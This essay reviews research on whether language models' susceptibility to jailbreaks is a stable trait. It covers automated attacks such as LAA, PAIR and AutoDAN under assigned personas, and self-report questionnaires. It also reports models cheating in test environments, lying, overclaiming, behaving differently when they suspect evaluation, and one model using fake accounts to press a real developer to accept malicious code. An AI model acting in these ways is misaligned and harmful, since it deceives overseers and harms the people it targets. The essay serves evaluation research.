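Pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, also leaves its own pattern of weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models, each with a billion parameters. They took three models pretrained on each of 25 collections of data. The three differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order. Each of the 150 models responded 20 times to each of 3,212 attack prompts.

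The researchers recorded how often each prompt worked on each model and, after correcting for chance variation, correlated these rates between models. Copies from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. This fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only a little further, to 0.779, for models trained on different data. Many prompts therefore work well on all the models or badly on all of them, but each run also has its own weaknesses that remain after safety training.

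The best attack also depended on the run. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order was reversed in 2% of comparisons with a copy from the same run and in 25% of comparisons with a model from another run on the same data. Since these leads almost always held between copies, few can be due to chance. The reversals between runs therefore reflect a real interaction between model and attack, as the patchwork view predicts.

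The overall rate of failure had somewhat different causes. The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the later training examples for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. So a model can have a general level of susceptibility as well as a particular pattern of weak points. All 150 models received the same safety training, so the study can't show how much differences in that training matter. In commercial models, which are also far larger, those differences may matter more than the pretraining run.

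### Traits that change together

If susceptibility belongs to a broader disposition, changing a related trait should change it too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen each of 24 traits in three models and measured the effect on the other 23. They used system prompts, examples in the prompt, training on 50 written answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for showing the trait.

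Hunter and colleagues ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits. For each model, they used altered versions of that model as the population, which kept size and developer constant. Three factors explained about half of the variance and were nearly the same in all three models. The first includes sycophancy, narcissism and power-seeking. The second includes agreeableness and caring about the user, and the third includes cooperation, honesty and rule-based ethics. If models had one general readiness to go along with people, one would expect sycophancy, agreeableness and cooperation to belong to the same factor.

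The researchers left harm refusal out of the factor analysis because they classed it as a safety behaviour rather than a personality trait, so the analysis doesn't show which factor, if any, it would join. They did find that after training on cooperative answers, all three models complied more with requests to harm a particular person or group, by an average of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is about a standard deviation. The same training made the models less agreeable and less caring towards the user, so it didn't simply make them more eager to please.

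Some of this increase probably had nothing to do with cooperation. In Qwen3.5-9B, training on written answers for other traits raised harmful compliance by 0.56 on average, and even training meant to encourage no trait raised it by 0.15. Hunter and colleagues call this drift, and in this model it was mostly back towards the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant. Training on almost anything may therefore make a model refuse less, perhaps leaving it more vulnerable to many attacks at once, though the study measured responses to direct requests, not attacks.

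Which traits changed together also depended on the training method. The side effects of training on written answers correlated at 0.71 with those of the same training on the other models, but at only 0.42 with those of reinforcement learning on the same model. If the traits had fixed links inside a model, the two methods should have produced more similar side effects. The written answers may also have shown several traits at once, in which case some of the links come from the examples rather than the model.

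## How far susceptibility changes with the situation

A model keeps the same weights from one conversation to the next, but its instructions and circumstances change. One company may deploy it as a tutor and another as a data analyst, and a safety tester may put it in conditions that few users would create. If susceptibility varies a lot with these differences, a test in one setting may poorly predict how the model behaves in another. Psychologists debated a similar problem with people for decades, and their answers help distinguish several kinds of variation that a single attack success rate combines.

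### Character and situation

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on how consistently people behave. He found that behavior in one situation only weakly predicted behavior in another, with correlations that seldom exceeded about 0.30. For instance, whether a child cheated in one setting did little to predict whether the same child would cheat in another. Other experiments suggest that trivial circumstances influence behavior. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less helpful, though critics dispute the validity of such experiments.

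Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is an unreliable measurement. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages from one set of days predicted those from another well. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if single acts correlate at 0.30, two averages of 20 acts each should correlate at about 0.90, though an average still predicts the next single act poorly.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda (1995) argued that averaging also discards something stable. Suppose one child lashes out when other children tease but stays calm when an adult gives a warning, and another child does the reverse. Both may be equally aggressive on average, but each has a dependable pattern, which psychologists call an if-then profile. William Fleeson (2001) described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. People in Fleeson's studies reported on their behaviour several times a day. Their behaviour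 varied widely from hour to hour, but each person's average changed little over time. Harry and Feng (2026) write in *Personas Are Not People* that such findings helped resolve the debate by showing that behaviour can vary a lot within each person while the differences between people remain stable.

Latent state-trait theory expresses this as a sum. For person $p$ in situation $s$, the observed behaviour is

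$$Y_{ps} = \tau_p + \sigma_{ps} + \varepsilon_{ps}$$

where $\tau_p$ is the trait, $\sigma_{ps}$ the state and $\varepsilon_{ps}$ measurement error. The share of variation that comes from stable differences between people is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(\tau)}{\text{Var}(\tau)+\text{Var}(\sigma)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, estimated how much of the variation in 26 psychological dimensions lies between people, using posts by 1,667 Reddit users who had each written in three different forums. The share averaged about 27%, leaving roughly 73% within people. With only one post per person in each forum, the method can't separate changes in a person's state from measurement error. That error may be large, because the two ways of scoring the posts hardly agreed on any given dimension (an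 average correlation of 0.06).

The state term also combines effects that a situation has on everyone alike with effects it has on one person in particular. Harry and Feng illustrate the second kind with a resident who ignores a flood alert from the city but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. Only this second kind changes how people rank on a trait.

If susceptibility is a trait, some language models would be more susceptible than others in nearly every situation, even if the rates at which they abandon their guidelines vary widely. If it follows an if-then profile, a given model would become more susceptible under the same conditions each time. If neither the ranking of models nor the pattern of changes recurs, a test result predicts a model's behavior only under the conditions of the test.

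### The same attacks under different roles

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, varied the situation while holding the attack constant. They use "operational state" to mean the condition a model is in because of prior context, such as a system prompt that assigns a role. They tested seven open models released in 2023 or 2024: four versions of Llama, plus Qwen2.5, Mistral and Vicuna. The attacks were PAIR, in which a second language model rewords the request; LAA, which adds text tuned by a search; and AutoDAN, an automated search that starts from human-written prompts.

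The researchers prepared each attack on 50 harmful requests with the model in its default state. They then sent the same text under five system prompts, each describing a person high in one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models always output the most probable next word, which removes most chance variation. The judge was GPT-4, which had agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 responses. Without an attack, no model complied with any of the requests under any of these prompts.

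These are the success rates under LAA, in %:

| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 96 | 90 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 98 | 100 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
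| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 96 | 96 |

Telling Llama 2 7B that it was a conscientious person raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The two largest falls, each of 52 points, were in Llama 3.1 8B. The extraverted role lowered LAA's success rate from 90% to 38%, and the agreeable role lowered AutoDAN's from 54% to 2%.

Park and colleagues stress that in 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one of the five roles made the model more susceptible than it was by default. But that is close to what we would expect if the default and the roles were interchangeable, since one of the roles would then have the highest rate in five-sixths of the pairs, or 17.5 of 21. Across the 105 comparisons between a role and the default, the role raised susceptibility in 52, lowered it in 33 and left it unchanged in 20. Averaged over all models and attacks, susceptibility was 38% by default,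 between 37% and 41% in four of the roles, and 33% in the agreeable role. The agreeable role's prompt also told the model to be "a moral compass", so it wasn't entirely unrelated to safety.

Three pairs of model and attack account for 77% of the variation that the roles produced: Llama 2 7B under LAA, Llama 3.1 8B under LAA, and Llama 3.1 8B under AutoDAN. In the typical pair, the highest and lowest of the six rates were 10 percentage points apart, or five requests out of 50.

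Park and colleagues suggest publishing a measure of this variation beside the success rate. Their State Sensitivity Indicator is

$$\text{SSI} = 1 - 2\,\text{SD}_s(\text{ASR})$$

where the standard deviation is taken over the six states, with rates written as fractions. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B look alike under LAA by default (88% and 90%), but their indicators are 0.88 and 0.62. A high value shows only that a model is consistent. Vicuna has one of the highest, 0.98, because LAA nearly always succeeds against it.

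### Whether the models keep their order

Models' rates can shift a lot while their ranking stays stable. Park and colleagues' published rates allow a check using rank correlation, which compares the models' positions rather than their rates and equals 1 if the order is identical. The correlation between the default and each role averages 0.94 under both LAA and AutoDAN. It averages 0.79 under PAIR, where most rates are so low that a few requests can change the order. Under LAA, a role reversed the order of two models in only 7 of 105 comparisons.

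The variation across all 126 success rates breaks down similarly. The choice of attack accounts for about 41% of it, the model for 35% and the interaction between model and attack for 20%. Effects involving the role account for about 5% in total. These figures understate how much a role can change susceptibility, because LAA succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the models in every state, so their rates had little room to rise.

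With the attack held fixed, the intraclass correlation for these models is between 0.85 and 0.95, compared with 0.27 for Reddit users. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each of these rates averages 50 requests, as Epstein recommended, whereas each Reddit profile came from a single post. The seven models also range from the heavily safety-trained Llama 2 to the weakly protected Vicuna, and a group of more similar models would have a lower correlation.

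The models' ranking by susceptibility changes much more with the attack than with the role. In the default state, the rank correlations between the three pairs of attacks are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.41. Mistral, for example, complied with 98% of requests under LAA and 8% under AutoDAN. Averaging each model's rates over all six states can remove chance variation, but not a model's real weakness to a particular attack. If the roles were only adding noise, averaging should bring the attacks into closer agreement, but the average correlation is 0.64 by default and 0.58 after averaging, a negligible difference with seven models.

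The ranking is also much less reliable between models with similar default rates. Park and colleagues tested the two Llama 2 models under LAA with 15 more roles, such as "Resume Editor" and "Frontend Developer", from a public collection of user-shared prompts. By default, the smaller model was safer, with a rate of 2% against the larger model's 14%. Under the ordinary roles, the smaller model's rate ranged from 10% to 86% and averaged 52%, while the larger model's ranged from 4% to 64% and averaged 25%. The smaller model was less safe in 13 of the 15 roles, so a company that chose it based on the default test would probably have made the wrong choice for almost any job.

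The 2% may be unusually low because of how the researchers ran the test. When they made the model's word choice more random, matching the setting originally used for LAA, the default rate rose to 20% and the rates for the different roles moved closer together. Under AutoDAN, more randomness spread the roles' rates further apart.

### Patterns that recur

These shifts count as an if-then profile only if they repeat. The best evidence that they do comes from Llama 3.1 8B under LAA. On the original requests, LAA's success rate was highest in the default state, followed by the conscientious, open, neurotic, agreeable and extraverted states. Park and colleagues repeated the test on two other collections of harmful requests, using a simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases, and the six states came out in the same order both times. The chance of a random order matching on any one collection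 is 1 in 720.

Llama 2 13B had a partly stable profile. The open role gave the highest rate and the agreeable role the lowest on all three collections, but the neurotic role moved from second place to near the bottom. GPT-4o also wrote ten paraphrases of each role to test on this model. On average, the paraphrases ranked the roles in the same order as the original prompts, and the trait described explained 73.5% of the variation between wordings. The exact wording still mattered, as all five original prompts had rates 6 to 17 points below the average of their own paraphrases.

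These profiles are specific to a model and an attack. The conscientious role raised Llama 2 7B's rate by 56 points under LAA but hardly changed it under the other two attacks. The profiles also do not carry over to closely related models. Across the 15 ordinary roles, the rates of the two Llama 2 models correlate at −0.09, so the roles that weakened the smaller model did not predict which ones would weaken the larger. Park and colleagues conclude that no personality is safe or unsafe in itself. Such narrow profiles have limited value for testers, who need to measure each combination of model and attack separately.

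One result fits neither a trait nor a profile. On a larger set of 520 requests from the same source as the original 50, Llama 2 7B's pattern held up well, rising from 1.5% by default to 54% in the conscientious role. On the two other collections, LAA never succeeded against it in any of the six states. The change of judge can't explain this, since the phrase-matching judge had found much the same pattern as GPT-4 on the original requests. Something about the requests themselves evidently decides whether the role has any effect on this model. Topic may be part of the reason. Within the set of 520, no state got the model to comply with 67% of the requests about terrorism, but only 12% of the requests for malicious software resisted every state. (There were only 12 requests about terrorism.)

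The roles seem to affect the model itself rather than how well the attack fits it. When Park and colleagues prepared LAA separately under each role, about 80% of the resulting text was identical, and success rates didn't rise consistently. They also trained a probe to separate successful from failed attempts using Llama 2 13B's activations just before it answered. The average position of each state along the probe's direction correlated at 0.94 with its success rate. Some of that correlation is expected, because the probe was trained on successes and failures from those same states. On the 15 ordinary roles, which were not in its training data, the correlation was 0.61. This is moderate evidence that different roles strengthen or weaken refusal through a partly shared mechanism, at least in this model.

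### Irrelevant details and changes of scene

A system prompt is a fairly strong kind of context, since developers train models to follow it. Shaw and colleagues tried a weaker kind, inspired by the cinnamon rolls. They placed short descriptions or pictures before moral questions. These 60 distractors had no bearing on the answers and were split evenly between positive ones, such as a pleasant picnic, neutral ones, such as getting ready for work, and negative ones, such as a foul smell.

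In clear-cut scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, negative descriptions lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B chose the moral option by about 30 points on average. They lowered it by at most 9 points more than neutral descriptions did, so most of the drop came from adding any text at all, whether or not it was unpleasant. By contrast, when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday conduct, negative descriptions made it 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no description did, and 53 points more likely than neutral ones did. Instructions to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

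Negative text generally moved the models in the same direction on these short questions, and a shared effect like this isn't evidence against a stable trait. On longer dilemmas from an online forum, the direction differed between models, which could change how they rank, but Shaw and colleagues didn't report whether it did. For three of the four model families in their main tests, they used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. The effects on the fourth, GPT-4.1, were consistently smaller. Nobody pressed the models to break a rule, so the study shows that irrelevant context can sway a model's judgments, but not that it makes overrides more likely.

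Personality questionnaires show a similar mixture of stability and change. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a standard Big Five inventory to four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model plan and act in steps), first with no context and then after prompts that placed them in one of six locations or described one of six life events. Repeated runs without context gave nearly the same scores, but repeatability in one situation is a much weaker property than consistency across situations. A prompt that placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a bar raised its extraversion score by more than 7 points on a scale that runs to 60.

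AutoGen, one of the frameworks, was much less steady. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, while the score of GPT-4o-mini, the model it runs on, typically fell by about 2. The weights were the same, so the extra instability must come from the surrounding software. Testing only the bare model could therefore miss how much an agent built on it changes between settings.

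A model could still have an internal property that affects its behavior in many situations. The psychologist Gordon Allport held that one trait can lead to different acts, so that an agreeable person offers reassurance in one setting and a compromise in another. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found internal features that work this way in an 8-billion-parameter model. Strengthening or weakening a single feature moved the model's advice towards or away from a Big Five trait across varied situations. Because they created these differences by altering one model, the result shows that a broad internal cause is possible, but not that such causes explain why existing models differ.

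### Being tested as a situation

The situation also includes whether a conversation looks like a test, which may matter most for current models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

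Some arithmetic shows what this does to inference. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be its override rates with and without that suspicion. The tester observes

$$\text{ASR} = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

With $q = 0.96$, an observed rate of 1% is compatible with $p_1 = 0$ and $p_0 = 25\%$. The tester could look only at the unsuspecting cases, but 500 attempts would yield only about 20 of them. Even if all 20 failed, the true rate for such cases could plausibly be as high as 14%. These cases may also be unusual in other ways.

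That is a worst case, because a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls a model "evaluation invariant" if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being evaluated. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits, it judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, the company said little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

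A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise, and this belief seems to have led it to treat the attacks as permissible. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*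 (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested.

Models' ability to recognise tests could also make susceptibility look like a stable trait. Suppose two models each give way to 20% of attacks of every kind in ordinary use (the figures are invented). One recognises 90% of tests and always refuses when it does, so its measured rate is 2% for every kind of attack. The other behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use, so its measured rate is 20%. In a larger group of such models, measured rates would correlate strongly across attacks because some models recognise tests more often than others. This is unlikely to explain results from small models released in 2023, but it is a serious alternative explanation for results from the newest ones.

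Testers can check whether susceptibility depends on the situation by changing only the cues that a model is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on how often two versions of Claude Fable cheated in an environment built to tempt them. Adding an opening line that said the environment was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 cheated more in both conditions, and the gap between the models doubled when the line was added. This looks like the start of an if-then profile, a consistent pattern in how a model's behaviour varies with the situation, though one environment can't show that the pattern recurs.

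Another comparison by peralice suggests that the models' order may not always hold. Across a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. But on a closer reading, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus did, and the large difference was confined to environments that were recognisably traps.

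## Whether a model's account of itself predicts its behaviour

Models give stable answers when asked how cautious or compliant they are, but so far these answers have predicted their behaviour poorly. Asking is much easier than testing a model against many attacks in many situations, and it is roughly how psychologists measure many traits in people.

### Reliable answers and valid ones

A typical questionnaire item is a statement such as "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse", which the model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers often send each item in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and repeat it because answers vary by chance. If a statement describes the opposite of the trait, they subtract the rating from 6. A model's score is its average over a group of related items.

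Self-report scores are reliable if a model gets much the same score each time, and valid if they measure the intended trait. Valid scores should help predict behaviour. Scores can be reliable without being valid, because a model that has learned to call itself cautious may do so every time, whether or not it is.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that training can make a model's descriptions of itself more consistent without making them predict its behaviour. On standard questionnaires, including one for the Big Five personality traits, the answers of models trained to follow instructions varied about 40% less than those of the same models before that training. The researchers then gave 12 instruction-trained models several behavioural tasks, including a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically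 significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

### Personality types and attack success

An earlier paper, *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), linked models' personality directly to the success of attacks. The researchers used the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 types along four dimensions, such as extraversion against introversion. A model's answers often changed when the options came in a different order, so they averaged 30 runs. They then tried three attacks on 16 versions of Llama 2 7B, each trained by another team towards one of the types. The attacks succeeded 1.5, 10.5 and 15.9 percentage points more often on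 the more extraverted versions.

These differences are weak evidence that personality makes a model easier to attack. All 16 versions come from one small model, and the training that made some of them sound outgoing may also have taught them to comply. The same paper found that safety training made 8 of 11 other models more extraverted, so extraversion can't simply be a sign of weak safeguards. Park and colleagues also changed how often attacks succeeded by assigning personalities to models. But neither study shows that an unaltered model's answers predict how it will respond to attacks.

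### A questionnaire written for models

These questionnaires may predict models' behaviour poorly because psychologists wrote them for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tested this explanation by writing 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing, hedging and agreeing with users. Of these, 240 were statements to rate and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Each of 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times.

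A factor analysis of the statements produced five factors:

| Factor | What a high score describes |
|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapting to the user and engaging with their needs |
| Deference | Treating instructions as fixed and withholding judgment |
| Boldness | Giving original and opinionated answers |
| Guardedness | Refusing readily and being cautious about unclear requests |
| Verbosity | Adding caveats, background and offers that nobody asked for |

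Contreras kept the 100 statements that fitted these factors best. The same five factors appeared in both halves of the runs, and the models' scores in the two halves correlated at 0.965 or higher. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so a different group of models might produce different factors.

Deference and Guardedness are the closest to susceptibility, since one might expect a deferential, unguarded model to be easy to override. Deference could hardly distinguish between the models, because all 25 scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. Guardedness varied more, from 2.77 to 4.67.

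To compare these scores with behaviour, Contreras gave every model 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, collecting 2,500 responses. Three language models judged the responses, each skipping those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. People and judges used the same five statements, such as the one for Guardedness, that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

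Models that described themselves as guarded did not seem more guarded to the people who read their responses. The correlation was −0.14 for Guardedness and averaged 0.09 over the five factors. The average correlation between self-reports and the judges' ratings was 0.13. By contrast, people and judges agreed with each other at 0.51 on average and at 0.63 on Guardedness. (An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for Guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras corrected a scoring error.)

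### Why noisy ratings don't explain the result

People often disagreed about individual responses, and noisy ratings pull correlations towards zero. Contreras estimated how much by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into two halves and checking how well the halves agreed. For Guardedness, the human ratings have a reliability of 0.62 and the self-reports one of 0.975, so the ceiling on the observed correlation, the square root of their product, is about 0.78. If the models' descriptions of themselves had been perfectly accurate, the study should have found a correlation near 0.78, not −0.14. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be without the noise:

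| Factor | Observed | Ceiling | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Guardedness has the highest ceiling, so noise in the ratings is a particularly poor explanation for its result. People and judges also agreed too well for the ratings to be mostly noise. Verbosity is the one factor on which the models' accounts may be fairly accurate, although self-reported Verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

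The small number of models is a more serious source of uncertainty. With 25 models, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.14 runs from about −0.51 to 0.27. Even the top of that range is only about 0.35 after correction, so the study makes a close link unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

Part of the problem may be that some models agree with statements more readily than others, regardless of content. In the published scoring key, agreeing with any of the 16 Guardedness statements raises the Guardedness score, while agreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness statements lowers the Responsiveness score. A model can raise its Responsiveness score by denying both that it follows instructions exactly and that it treats them as a starting point. A model that agreed with everything would score as guarded, bold and verbose, but not as responsive or deferential. Contreras found only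 small gaps between items originally written in opposite directions, but accepts that a tendency to agree may have made the scales look more consistent than they are.

### Ordinary prompts and attacks

Most of the 20 prompts gave the models no reason to be guarded, such as questions about when the Roman Empire fell and how many litter boxes two cats need. Only four targeted Guardedness, including a request for a realistic thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence. On those four, self-reported Guardedness correlated at 0.35 with people's ratings (95% interval −0.05 to 0.62). A model's account of its caution may therefore be more accurate on prompts where caution matters, but the evidence is weak because each model had only six to nine ratings on these prompts on average.

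None of the study's prompts was an attack, so it can't show whether self-reports predict attack success. A model could be very cautious about a thriller and still abandon its guidelines when a user gives it a persona, or it could answer every ordinary question freely and resist every attack. But the study does remove one reason to expect self-reports to predict attack success, because even items written specifically for models mostly failed to predict ordinary behaviour.

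### Whether better questions would help

Asking a model what it would do in a particular situation might predict its behaviour better than asking what it is generally like. The 60 scenarios provide a partial test, because they covered the same 12 topics as the statements. If both formats measured the same tendencies, they should have ranked the models similarly. The average correlation between them was −0.07, so they can't both be good measures. The scenarios could still be the better measure, since Contreras did not compare the answers to them with behaviour.

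Other studies have found that the format matters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that models' stated values matched their forced choices much better when the models could give a neutral answer to the questions about values. Letting them stay neutral in the choices reduced the correlation to around zero or below. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), the stated value priorities of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a weak negative correlation with the priorities behind their choices in dilemmas (−0.12 and −0.32). The choices were also more consistent than the statements.

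*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) provides the best evidence for asking more specific questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a particular task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at an average of 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Big Five scores predicted almost none of this behaviour.

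For sycophancy, the closest of these behaviours to an override, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the task was in a separate conversation from the questions. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both conditions, but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. The questions had apparently changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so specific questions may work for some behaviours. But these correlations compare the same model under different settings and system prompts. They don't show whether self-reports would rank different models correctly, which a measure of susceptibility as a trait must do.

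Models are much better at predicting their response to a specific request. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, with paraphrases, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. When the models received the same requests in new conversations, their predictions were right 80% to 95.7% of the time, with Llama 3.1 405B the lowest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Those borderline cases are probably more like attacks, which work by turning a likely refusal into an answer.

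Llama distinguished the requests it would refuse from those it would answer about as well as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it predicted refusal far too often. On requests it nearly always answered, its predictions were right only 69% of the time. A tester who ranked models by their predicted refusals would therefore think Llama stricter than it is. Gondil tested no attacks, and asking a model how it would respond to one would save little effort anyway, because the tester would have to write the attack first and could simply send it.

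### When training changes behaviour but not the description

Self-reports could still help show that a model has changed. Some evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully more broadly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that these models' ratings of their own misalignment correlated strongly with how harmful their answers were.

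Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that whether a model's account of itself predicts its behaviour depends on its training data. They trained six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B and asked each whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The three trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned description. The three trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet when asked each question ten times, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

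Asking the models to choose between two descriptions of themselves did not reveal the change, although their self-ratings on other questions moved somewhat towards misalignment. A developer who relied on that choice would have approved three harmful models. The same could happen with susceptibility if training weakened a model's refusals but the model still described itself as cautious.

### Testing self-reports against attacks

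None of this is strong evidence against the trait view, because a model could have a stable susceptibility to many kinds of attack and still describe itself inaccurately, just as a person can be easily persuaded without knowing it. The high reliability of questionnaire scores is likewise no evidence for the trait view, because models may only have learned a consistent way of describing themselves.

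A direct test would ask unaltered models the questions in one set of conversations and subject them to several kinds of attack in another, then check whether the answers predicted whether each attack succeeded. It would need more models than these studies had, since Contreras calculates that reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.40 takes about 50. People should also check a sample of the verdicts, because model judges may share some of the biases in self-reports. Self-reports on Responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, although a difference that large on one of five factors could be due to chance.

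Questionnaires would also have to be at least as useful as very small attack tests. Helm and colleagues predicted a model's overall attack success rate by combining the results of five requests with data on other models.
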